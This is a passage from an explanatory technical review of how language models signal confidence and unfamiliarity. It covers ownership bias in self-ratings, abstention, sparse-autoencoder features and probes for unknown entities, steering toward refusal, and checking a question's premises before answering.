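A better explanation for high confidence in fabrications may be that a model treats an answer differently when it is the model's own. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two open models with 3 billion parameters. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. The researchers then edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have given a different answer, and measured how strongly it now favoured high ratings over low ones.

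One question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had wrongly answered "architect". The researchers tried four kinds of replacement. The preference score is the model's average raw score for numbers from 70 to 99 minus its average for numbers from 0 to 30. The changes below are averages over many questions put to Qwen2.5-3B.

| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high numbers |
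|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| The true answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase | Board game | −8.68 |

Correcting the model's mistake lowered its confidence about as much as replacing the mistake with nonsense. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence depends on whether it produced the statement rather than on whether the statement is true.

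However, they looked for the source of overconfidence only in wrong answers where replacing the answer with the correct one had sharply reduced the model's confidence, and excluded those where it had raised confidence. The −8.50 is therefore partly a result of how they chose the cases. The other three rows are more informative because they show that, in these cases, the model responded to the loss of its original answer and not to the truth of the new one. The effect persisted under three other wordings of the confidence question, at about half to one and a half times its original size.

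Similar behaviour appears in larger models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on four-option multiple-choice questions. They asked each model for its confidence in each option separately, presenting the option either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Exactly one option is correct, so the four confidences should add up to 100%.

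When the options appeared as the model's own replies, the totals averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When the options came from the user, the totals were 135% to 243%. Models were overconfident in both cases, but more so when the answers appeared to be their own. The extra confidence averaged 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

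The researchers had inserted most of these answers into the model's turn, including three wrong ones for every question, so appearing there was enough to raise the model's confidence in an answer. They call this ownership bias. One prompt used "your answer" and the other "the answer", which may account for some of the gap. The bias also appeared on arithmetic problems, common misconceptions and open-ended questions. In GPT-5.2, the only commercial model they tested, the gap was 8 to 22 points.

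Their remedy is to copy the model's answer into the user's message before asking about it. This reduced the average calibration error from 0.61 to 0.43 for percentages and from 0.50 to 0.24 for the seven-step scale. These figures overstate the improvement, because three quarters of the answers in this test were wrong by design, so anything that lowered confidence in every answer would reduce the error. The researchers generally saw no clear separation between confidence in correct answers and confidence in incorrect ones. Users need that separation more than a lower average error to know which answers to distrust.

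Both studies suggest why it is a poor check to ask a model how sure it is after it has made something up. Once a model has written that the first cases of Marwalk fever date from 1974, the year is part of the conversation, in the model's own turn, so the model is then rating a position it has already taken. Neither study fully explains Mason and Anand's result, though, because having already taken a position should raise a model's confidence in correct answers too. Mason and Anand suggest that models can be fluent when they invent something and more hesitant when they recall an obscure fact. That could account for the difference, but they didn't test it separately.

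### Numbers, hedges and "I don't know"

The form of the reply also matters. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Alibaba's Qwen3-4B short logic stories. In one, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, and it is not in the black one. The model is asked whether the stamp is in the yellow case. The story leaves this open, so any certain answer is overconfident. The researchers used 300 open stories and 150 in which the clues settled the answer.

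| How the model could show doubt | What the prompt said | False certainty in open stories |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging, as in "the stamp might be…" | Answer according to the available information | 14% |
| Abstaining | Answer "I don't know" if the answer cannot be determined | 27% |
| Giving a number below 5 | Rate confidence in the answer from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain) | 80% |

The same model therefore looks either fairly cautious or almost always confident, depending on the format. The hedging figure excludes 61 replies that listed the possible places or repeated the clues. Counting those replies as acceptable would lower it to 11%.

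The numerical format may be less fair than the others. The model had to give its rating without first answering yes or no, so it wasn't clear which answer it was rating. A 5 could mean that the model was certain the story left the question open, but a user who saw the 5 couldn't tell this from ordinary overconfidence.

In this model, numerical confidence ratings seem to have little connection to the mechanism that produces hedges. Mazzaccara and colleagues identified 20 internal features that made the model more likely to write "might" or "could", and tripled their strength in cases where it had been wrongly certain. This fixed about 94% of the errors in the hedging format and 30 of the 82 in the abstention format, but changed only 1 of the 241 wrong numerical ratings.

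The result comes from one small model with its reasoning mode switched off. The stories also contain everything needed to see that the answer is open, whereas a question about Marwalk fever doesn't reveal whether the illness exists. A model that writes "might" when two cases remain possible may still fail to hedge about an illness it has never encountered.

### Confidence that affects what models do

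In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) argue that models do have a useful sense of confidence, though the findings so far might suggest otherwise. They took 1,000 difficult factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, and gave each one four answer options. Four models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3 27B, first chose an answer to each question. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to that answer and, in a separate step, asked the model to rate its confidence in the answer on a ten-point scale of words from "no chance" to "almost certain".

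The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They were more likely to abstain on questions where they had been less confident in their original answer. GPT-4o was equally likely to abstain or answer when its confidence was about 77%, after an adjustment to make its probabilities better calibrated. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did.

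To test whether confidence caused the abstention, the researchers altered Gemma's hidden states while it read the question. They took the difference between its hidden states in high-confidence and low-confidence cases, then added or subtracted that difference at varying strengths. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without any alteration, 66.5% with the strongest shift toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift toward high confidence.

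This is good evidence that something in the hidden states controls abstention, but it isn't clear that confidence in the answer is the only thing involved. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so their alteration probably acted partly on the model's inclination to abstain.

In another test, models were told to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated percentage. They abstained more at higher thresholds but didn't follow the instruction literally. GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, even when its confidence was 80%. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers wrote 20 paraphrases of the prompt with the help of another model and used the one that worked best. The same threshold may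 therefore affect some models' abstention much more than others'.

The models' stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for token probability. It was worse than token probability at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence therefore reflects something that influences a model's behaviour, even when that something doesn't reliably indicate whether an answer is correct.

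### How both findings can hold

A model's confidence can influence whether it abstains without accurately predicting whether its answers are right. Kumaran and colleagues moved Gemma's abstention rate by almost 60 percentage points by altering its hidden states, yet Gemma's confidence distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.62. GPT-4o's confidence was much more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.90, but its abstentions followed that confidence only loosely. In the forced-choice test, GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right and 36.3% wrong. With the option to abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. Abstaining therefore removed 53% of its correct answers and 63% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

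Abstention also changes which answers a user sees. Suppose a model is asked about 100 invented illnesses. Its internal confidence is low for 70 of them, so it abstains. Its confidence is high for the other 30, perhaps because the names resemble real ones, so it answers and rates each answer at 90%. Its confidence has guided its behaviour in every case, and it has correctly declined 70 questions. But a tester who looks only at the answers will find 30 fabrications, all with high confidence.

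Timing may also play a part. The decision whether to answer comes before the model has produced an answer it could favor, while a rating requested afterwards is open to ownership bias. Timing can't be the whole explanation, since Kumaran and colleagues also collected their verbal ratings after the model had answered and still found them informative.

The studies used different questions too. Every question that Kumaran and colleagues asked had a correct answer among its options, although they warned the model in the prompt that some might have no correct answer. When they examined Gemma's hidden states just before the options appeared, they found almost no trace of either kind of confidence. The signal they studied arose when Gemma processed the four options. A user who asks an open question about Marwalk fever supplies no options, so the same signal may not be available until the model has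 started to produce possible answers.

### A better way to ask

No single way of asking is reliable, but the evidence favours some over others. For a question about an unfamiliar entity, a tester could proceed like this:

1. Ask how likely the entity is to exist, in a new conversation, before the model has said anything about it.
2. Ask the actual question in another conversation, and say that "I don't know" and "this doesn't exist" are acceptable replies.
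3. If the model answers, copy the answer into a user message in a third conversation. Ask how likely it is to be correct, and say that it counts as wrong if the entity doesn't exist.
4. Use the lower of the two ratings, since an answer can't be more credible than its premise.

A scale of words is probably better than a percentage for rating an answer. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, word ratings were more vulnerable to ownership bias than percentages, but their calibration error was much lower when the answer came from the user. P(True) had an even lower error, 0.19 on average, but it requires access to token probabilities. Testers should use the ratings to sort answers by how much checking they need. An answer rated "high" doesn't necessarily have an 83% chance of being correct, even if a paper converts "high" to 0.83.

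Any confidence cut-off has to be set using a test set that includes both rare real entities and invented ones. The cut-off will probably differ between models, as the instructed thresholds did, and may shift if the prompt changes.

Very little of this procedure has been tested on fictitious entities:

| Method | Evidence on invented entities | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the question before answering | Liu and colleagues found lower ratings | Models from 2023, odd-looking names, common controls |
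| Rating its own answer afterwards | Mason and Anand found higher ratings for fabrications | Small models, no breakdown of the result |
| Rating existence | *PhantomBench* asked a yes-or-no version | No graded confidence |
| Rating the answer as the user's | None in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests | May lead the model to accept the premise |
| Abstaining below a stated threshold | None in Kumaran and colleagues' tests | All questions had answers |

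Asking models how sure they are seems to work better before they answer than after, but the two studies also used different models, questions and wording. A fair comparison would ask the same models both ways about the same invented names.

Moving the answer into the user's message is the riskiest step to apply to questions about invented entities. It lowered confidence on ordinary questions, where the model had some knowledge to judge the answer by. The model has no such knowledge of an invented illness, so a message that dates the first cases of Marwalk fever to 1974 may seem like evidence that the illness is real. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that models challenged false claims less often when users sounded surer of them. A neutral wording, such as "a proposed answer is 1974", should reduce the pressure to agree.

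A tester can check the step by having the model rate answers about Marwalk fever and Haverhill fever, the obscure but real illness from the earlier example. The model rates each answer twice, first when it appears in the model's turn and then when it appears in the user's. Repeating this with many pairs of real and invented illnesses would show whether the change helps. If confidence falls by the same amount for both kinds, the calibration error may shrink, but the ratings will be no more useful for telling them apart.

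## Reading unfamiliarity from the model's internal states

A model computes thousands of intermediate numbers from a question before it writes the first word of its reply. Anyone who runs an open model can save these numbers and look for signs that a name is unfamiliar. Because the numbers are computed before the model has given an answer, they avoid one of the problems with asking it how sure it is. The signs are often strong, but they mostly measure familiarity. The model may still answer incorrectly about a familiar name, and a name it finds unfamiliar may belong to a real person.

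### How a model recalls a fact

A language model is a stack of layers. At each layer, it has one hidden state, a vector of numbers, for every token of the text so far. Attention heads update these vectors by copying information from one token's position to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers update them by processing each position separately, and also store much of what the model has learned about the world.

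If a prompt asks where LeBron James was born, recall works roughly like this:

1. Attention heads in the early layers gather the pieces of the name at its last token, "James".
2. MLP layers add what the model has learned about him to the hidden state there, such as his sport and home town.
3. Attention heads in later layers copy the requested detail to the end of the prompt.
4. The model converts the hidden state at the end of the prompt into probabilities for the next token.

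Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found this pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They copied hidden states from a run with a familiar name into a run with an unfamiliar one, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer this restored.

When a name is invented, the second step can add little beyond what the name itself suggests, such as a nationality. The model still has to reply, and it will guess unless something in it favours "I don't know".

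### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues searched for that something with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state x as a sum of fixed directions d, each multiplied by an activation a, plus a constant b:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each direction is a feature. Only a few features are active at any token, and people can often tell what those few respond to.

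The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the model for facts about each. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the cases in between. They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name and gave every feature a separation score:

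score for unknown names = share of unknown names where it is active − share of known names where it is active

A feature's score for unknown names is the fraction of unknown names on which it is active minus the fraction of known names on which it is active. The score for known names reverses the subtraction. For example, a feature active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones scores 0.85 for unknown players. To find features that work for any subject, the researchers ranked each one by its lowest score across the four entity types. A feature that scores 0.60 on all four ranks above one that scores 0.95 on players and 0.10 on songs.

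The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Wilson Brown" (a non-existent player), "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". But the names used to find it came from Wikidata, so most of the unknown names belonged to real things. The feature indicates that the model can't recall facts about a name, whether the name belongs to an obscure village or an invented one.

To see whether the feature affects behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They added the feature's direction to the hidden states at the end of the name and the end of the prompt:

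new x = x + αd

Refusals rose to nearly 100% for all four entity types. Strengthening the corresponding feature for known names reduced refusals slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, so it could have effects the feature never has naturally. The researchers avoided this problem in a second test by editing the model's weights so that no component could write in the feature's direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence that the model normally uses the feature when it declines.

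The feature also seems to interfere with recall. When the researchers strengthened it on a familiar name, the later attention heads attended less to that name, so they had less to copy.

These features had much less influence on the model's stated confidence. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and strengthening the features shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" only slightly. A model can therefore have a clear internal sign that a name is unfamiliar and still say it knows the name.

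### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the same behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a copy of the model with its MLP layers replaced by 30 million features that are easier to interpret, then traced which features raised or lowered the activation of others. They tested the resulting explanations by altering features in the original model.

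When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. Features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant switch this group on, so declining appears to be the default. "Unknown name" features reinforce this default and seem to switch on whenever a name appears.

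When the question named Michael Jordan instead, features for Jordan activated others that represent known entities and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude answered "Basketball". On this account, the model declines by default and answers only when something in the question registers as familiar.

Most of the interventions fitted this explanation. Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question made Claude name seemingly random sports, including chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying explanations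 for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the same circuit may not explain every refusal.

### A famous researcher and somebody else's paper

The researchers also asked Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, Claude declined to answer.

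Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, but more weakly. The known-answer features were inactive for Batson. Suppressing these features strongly in the Karpathy question eventually made Claude decline to answer, and activating them in the Batson question made it fabricate an answer.

This helps explain why a fabrication can look so confident. Recognising Karpathy's name is good evidence that he exists and has written papers, but weak evidence that the model can name one. If recognition suppresses the "can't answer" features anyway, the model becomes less likely to decline. Most of the probability can then go to whatever the model associates with Karpathy and deep learning, and the paper Claude named is among the best known in the field. Lindsey and colleagues did not report the probability of the answer, so this last step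 is plausible but untested.

The same mechanism would explain why, as Fan and colleagues suggested, partial familiarity leads to fabrication. A niche artist's name, or an invented name that resembles a famous one, may be just familiar enough to suppress a refusal.

### Famous, obscure and invented names

Determining whether an entity exists requires a signal that separates invented names from obscure ones. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, looked for such a signal in four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names each for athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The invented names were plausible in Polish, like "Roman Lewandowicz", which echoes the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

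Brzezinka trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the hidden state at the end of the question "Who is…?" The results for athletes were:

| Comparison | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Famous or invented | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous or obscure | 0.998–1.00 |
| Obscure or invented | 0.82–0.91 |

The near-perfect scores therefore measure fame. The lower scores in the last row are well above chance, but they may partly reflect how the names look. With the larger models' tokenizer, the number of tokens in a name alone scored 0.64 on that comparison.

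The models almost never acted on this information. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about the athletes, 1,680 of them about obscure or invented people. Only two of the 2,520 were refusals, and one was a hedge.

The Karpathy problem also appeared on a larger scale, with familiar names not guaranteeing correct answers. The smallest model's hidden states separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but under strict grading the model did not answer correctly every time for any of the 42 famous athletes. The largest model did for 19.

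Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. A probe separated 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, from 50 about real ones with an AUROC of 1.00. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. Some of the perfect score may come from odd-looking names, because the length of a name's vector before any processing separated the two kinds of question with 83% accuracy.

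Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times and saw no change in refusals, which seems to contradict Ferrando and colleagues. The amplified feature was in layer 22, after the heads in layers 18 and 20 that Ferrando and colleagues had found extracting facts, so it may come too late to interfere with recall. The steering methods also differed, since Galeone and colleagues amplified the feature's existing activity while Ferrando and colleagues added a large fixed vector. Either difference could explain the conflict, and in either case a feature that detects unfamiliarity does not necessarily control refusals.

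Galeone and colleagues had more success with a direction built from words that typically open cautious replies and refusals. It raised the refusal rate from 13% to 60% on 30 less obvious fictions, such as the Treaty of Valmora, and caused one false refusal among 55 questions about real things.

### False premises about famous entities

A familiarity signal can't flag the question about Einstein's Nobel Prize for relativity, because the name, the prize and the theory are all famous. Recognizing the name may also make a correction less likely. In Claude, the "can't answer" features are also active when the model corrects or questions a user's premise, and they help produce the correction. Einstein's name might suppress them as Jordan's did. Nobody has tested this directly, and models do correct many false premises about famous people, so they must have some way to do so despite recognizing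 the name.

Yuan and colleagues looked for a more specific cause in two Llama 2 chat models. One of their altered questions asked why Einstein had received the 1920 prize, although the models could recall that he won the 1921 one. To find the attention heads responsible for the error, they used three runs:

1. Run the faulty question, followed by a sentence with a blank for the true year. Record the output of every head and the score the model gives to "1921".
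2. Replace "1920" with "XX", run the question again and record the new outputs.
3. Run the original question again with every head fixed at its output from the first run, except one, which gets its output from the second.

If the score for "1921" rises in the third run, the false year was interfering with recall through that head. A few heads in the first half of the layers had a much larger effect than the others. In the examples the researchers examined, these heads attended mostly to neighbouring tokens, so they processed "1920" without connecting it to Einstein.

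The researchers then silenced these heads at the position of the false words. The table shows how often the models' answers contained the true fact.

| Model | Film questions, before and after | Prize questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.5% → 77.7% | 14.4% → 38.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.3% → 59.0% | 4.8% → 24.3% |

In the smaller model this took only five heads, and silencing random heads made no difference. Heads identified using prize questions worked almost as well on film questions in the 7B model, at about 77%, but results in the 13B model ranged from 38% to 63%.

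This is good evidence that these heads contribute to the error. The method can't detect false premises, though, because someone has to mark the false words before it can silence any heads. Silencing them also partly blocks the model's access to "1920", so it may answer as if the year were missing, without detecting the contradiction. All the questions had false premises, so the scores don't show whether silencing the heads would worsen answers to questions without them.

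*H-Neurons* (2025) identified a small set of neurons whose activity predicts hallucination. Strengthening these neurons generally made models more compliant on four tests, including FalseQA, whose questions contain obvious errors. This suggests that accepting a false premise partly reflects a broader tendency to comply.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) studied attention to false claims in a different task, in which a model has to confirm that a user holds a belief, even if it is false. Models often failed because they checked the facts instead. Reducing one model's attention to the claim raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, but lowered its accuracy at fact-checking false claims from 83% to 80%. Suppressing attention to false words can therefore make a model worse at checking them. Neither study repeated the experiment on individual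 heads, so its result still rests on two models from 2023.

### Training a probe

A probe gives each question a probability based on its hidden state h:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b that best fit a set of labelled examples. With questions about Marwalk fever, Haverhill fever and many similar names, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on each question and save the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, at every layer. The model doesn't need to generate anything yet.
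2. Label each question with what the probe should predict, such as whether the name is invented, whether the model will refuse or whether its answer will be wrong.
3. Train the probe on some of the names and test it on others. All the questions about one name should stay together, or the probe can score well by memorising names.
4. Choose the best layer on data that plays no part in the final test.

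The last step matters because the best of many layers can score well by chance. Brzezinka shuffled the labels, so there was nothing to learn, and reran the whole procedure with 84 names. In one shuffle out of 20, the best layer's probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model.

A less obvious risk is that the probe only detects what is in the question. Suppose a model fails on most questions about 2025. The hidden state contains information about every word in the prompt, including the year, so a probe that has only learned to detect "2025" will seem to predict failure. A tester could get the same result from the text of the question alone, without examining the model's internal states.

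Kazei therefore compared each probe with four classifiers that had no access to the hidden state. One used the question's words, and the other three used properties such as its length and the years it mentioned. Two of those three also used the question's subject. The classifier given the most information also used whether the question was well known, obscure or recent. Only the probe's margin over the best of the four counts as evidence from inside the model. In one demonstration, a probe distinguished questions about recent events from those about older ones with 98.2% accuracy, but a text-only classifier reached 95.2%.

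### What Kazei's probes predicted

The main test used Qwen3-1.7B and the 784 questions whose token probabilities are described in an earlier section. A probe at the last layer predicted whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly, separating the 147 refusals from the 402 wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944. The table shows how much accuracy the hidden state added over the best text-only classifier.

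| What the probe predicts | Questions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, recent events only | 393 | +9.6 |
| Correct or not | 784 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, older facts only | 296 | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure older facts only | 153 | −2.5 |

The gains for refusals were about four times the typical variation between test runs. Those for correctness were within it.

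The probe barely improved on the question's text at telling fabricated answers from correct ones, which is where most users need help. They can recognise a refusal by reading the reply, but they can't easily tell whether an answer is fabricated.

The result also covers only one kind of refusal, since all 147 refusals were on questions about events after the supposed end of the model's training data. The model never declined an older question, though it answered 156 of them wrongly. When Kazei translated the probe's direction into tokens, the ten highest-scoring were all forms of "as", the usual start of "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The probe had therefore mostly learned to detect that the model was about to begin with this phrase. Its gain within recent questions shows that it detected more than a recent date, but doesn't show that it would respond to an invented illness.

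The probe for correctness did much better in another model, Llama 3.2 3B. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, it beat the text-only classifiers by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei excluded its refusals, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained only 5.8 points on PopQA, so size does not explain the gap. Kazei suspects the gap comes from a stage of Llama's training that taught it to decline questions it tended to get wrong. A tester can't assume that a probe will work on one model because it worked on another.

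### Pushing a model towards refusal

Kazei also tried to change the model's replies by adding the probe's direction to the hidden state once, just before the first word. The table shows results for 30 questions of each kind. The push towards refusal was 0.9 times as long as the average hidden state, and the push away from it was 1.2 times as long.

| Original reply | After a push towards refusal | After a push away from refusal |
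|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 97% opened like a refusal, 30% were refusals | 10% were refusals |
| Refusal | 100% were refusals | 17% were refusals, 77% wrong answers |
| Correct answer | 57% were still correct | 93% were still correct |

Most of the wrong answers gained a cautious opening but still gave an answer, such as a reply that begins "As of 2024" and then states a false fact. Making the model start with such words, without changing its hidden state, also produced refusals in about a third of cases. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply begins. Pushing the model away from refusal supports this, because it mostly turned refusals into fabrications and seldom into correct answers.

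Gemma 2 2B was easier to change. A very large push turned 87% of its wrong answers into refusals. Pushes no larger than the hidden state turned 30% to 40% into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for pushes of the same size in random directions. Llama 3.2 3B gave only 12 suitable wrong answers, too few for a clear test.

### Whether fabrication has its own signature

Kazei searched the 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder for one that marks fabrication in Qwen3-1.7B. Refusals had several distinctive features, related to hedging, apologies and official-sounding language. Strengthening one of them made the start of a refusal the most probable first token in all 30 wrong answers tested. Kazei found no comparable feature for wrong answers, whose strongest features reflected the topic or phrasing, and concludes that a fabrication is an ordinary attempt to answer in which the fact is missing.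 But the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in these hidden states, so a signature of fabrication could be in the other half.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, reach the opposite conclusion from Gemma 2 9B. They argue that a small number of features drive factual errors, and they rank each feature by how strongly it favours the wrong answer over the right one:

C = a × d·(u_wrong − u_correct)

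Here a is the feature's activation, d is its direction, and each u is the direction that makes the model more likely to write the corresponding answer. A classifier using the top 100 of 131,072 features had an AUROC of 0.93 on HaluEval, the data set it was trained on, and 0.80 on TriviaQA. The best earlier method tested reached 0.84 and 0.79.

Their examples suggest that the two positions are closer than they look. One feature was associated with wrongly giving the year 1993, another with confusing Tesla and Edison, and a third with swapping celebrities such as Tolkien and Rowling. A feature that promotes "1993" causes an error only when the answer is some other year. It represents what the model is about to write rather than a general state of making things up. The formula selects features of this kind.

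The detection scores don't show whether the features cause errors either. The eight methods compared didn't include a classifier that saw only the text, so some of the 0.93 could come from the wording of the questions and answers. The classifier's smaller lead on TriviaQA, less than two points over the best earlier method, is consistent with that. Chen and colleagues propose altering the features as a next step, which would test directly whether they cause errors.

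*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-tested the neurons from *H-Neurons*. It confirmed that such neurons predict hallucination, and that suppressing them as a group changes accuracy more than suppressing random ones. But the selected neurons only represented larger groups of correlated neurons, and none was selected for all three question sets. Fabrication leaves traces in these models, but the traces are spread across many neurons and depend partly on the subject.

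Kazei's account also differs from Anthropic's on what a model does by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline unless a familiar name suppresses the refusal, whereas Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer unless something, such as a recent date, triggers a refusal. Both accounts can be correct because they describe different models. Of the questions about recent events that each model failed to answer correctly, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% and Qwen declined 37%. A model like Qwen may fabricate an answer about Marwalk fever without suppressing a refusal, which would leave a probe no suppressed refusal to detect. For such a model, training the probe to recognise unfamiliar names is more promising than training it to recognise fabrication, although it would also flag Haverhill fever and would miss the mistake about Karpathy.

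## Checking the premise before answering

Probes require access to a model's internals, and they don't show which part of a question is wrong. Another approach, which works with any chatbot, is to list what the question assumes and check each assumption before answering. This catches many false premises, but it also leads models to reject true ones. Because most questions people ask are sound, it can do more harm than good.

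### Why models skip the check

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added an unsupported detail to mathematical word problems. One version of a question read, "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?" Another replaced the birthplace with the claim that Jones sold each item for $3. The problem itself mentioned neither detail. The model replied that it had no financial information when given the birthplace, but multiplied and answered $42 when given the price. Four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters called such questions unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when they could use the added detail in a calculation.

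Accepting a price for the sake of argument is reasonable, as Madiraju acknowledges, so $42 isn't necessarily a mistake. But the result suggests that models check for missing information more than for unsupported information. A question containing an invented term isn't obviously missing information either, which may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro defined many *PhantomBench* terms that it did not accept as real when asked directly. Checking the premise separately means first asking whether the term is real.

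### The procedure

The check has four steps:

1. List what the question assumes, including anything it only implies.
2. Rewrite each assumption as a claim that makes sense without the question.
3. Check each claim against the model's memory, a database or a web search, and mark it true, false or unresolved.
4. Answer if every claim is true. Correct the question if one is false. Otherwise, decline or say what is uncertain.

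Identifying a question's false assumption can be hard because the assumption may be unstated. Wang and Blanco (2025), in *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, give the example "How can we see the moon in the middle of the day?" Rewriting this question as a statement produces the true claim that the moon is visible by day, but misses the false assumption that people should see it only at night.

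The second step can easily introduce a new presupposition. "When did the journal publish this paper?" assumes that the journal published it, while "Did the journal publish this paper?" does not. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, improved automatic fact-checking by up to 2–5% by using checking questions that avoid such presuppositions.

Two questions show how the procedure works. The first is the one about the year Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity. The second is how many hives Marquand and Oyelaran observed in "Seasonal Drift in the Honeybee Waggle Dance" (*Animal Behaviour*, 2017), a paper invented for this example.

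| Claim | What a check would find | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein won a Nobel Prize | The official list has him for physics, 1921 | True |
| He won it for relativity | The citation singles out the photoelectric effect | False |
| *Animal Behaviour* published the bee paper in 2017 | The journal's full contents for 2017 don't include it | False |
| The bee paper exists somewhere | Large indexes of papers have no match | Unresolved |
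| Its authors observed a number of hives | Nobody can check this without the paper | Unresolved |

The reply to the first question should say that Einstein won the 1921 prize, but not for relativity. The reply to the second should say that *Animal Behaviour* published no such paper in 2017 and that a wider search didn't find it, then ask for a link rather than give a number of hives. A model working from memory could probably correct the question about Einstein, but it could say only that it doesn't recognise the bee paper.

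### Gains from evidence and from separate claims

Wang and Blanco tested the procedure on three of the test sets described earlier. GPT-4o wrote an average of 4.7 assumptions per question and then judged each one. If it judged any of them false, the question counted as faulty. The researchers gave it up to ten relevant sentences from Wikipedia as evidence. The scores measure how well each method separated faulty questions from sound ones.

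| What GPT-4o received or did | (QA)², accuracy | CREPE, F1 | FalseQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 72.3 | 62.6 | 73.8 |
| Question and evidence that the model wrote itself | 67.0 | 61.2 | 73.6 |
| Question and retrieved sentences | 76.5 | 69.2 | 83.9 |
| Separate assumptions, from memory | 71.4 | 69.5 | 82.9 |
| Separate assumptions and retrieved sentences | 73.9 | 69.9 | 86.0 |
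| Question and evidence that people chose | 86.0 | 74.1 | Not available |

Retrieval helped on all three datasets. Using evidence written by the model itself made results worse, probably because it repeated its own errors. Once GPT-4o had retrieved sentences, splitting the question into assumptions added little on CREPE and lowered accuracy on (QA)². Llama 3 70B, a weaker model, gained more, rising from 62.3 to 70.1 on CREPE and from 77.7 to 85.4 on FalseQA.

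The last row suggests that finding the right evidence is a larger obstacle than reasoning about it. In a sample of 300 errors, 24% came from irrelevant evidence. For a question about opening a door in a house, the search returned a passage about estate agents' open houses.

The clearest advantage of checking a question's assumptions separately is that it shows which one is wrong. If someone asks when the San Andreas Fault last erupted, a yes-or-no detector only flags the question as flawed. Checking each assumption shows that the fault is a real geological feature but can't erupt, which is most of the information a good reply needs.

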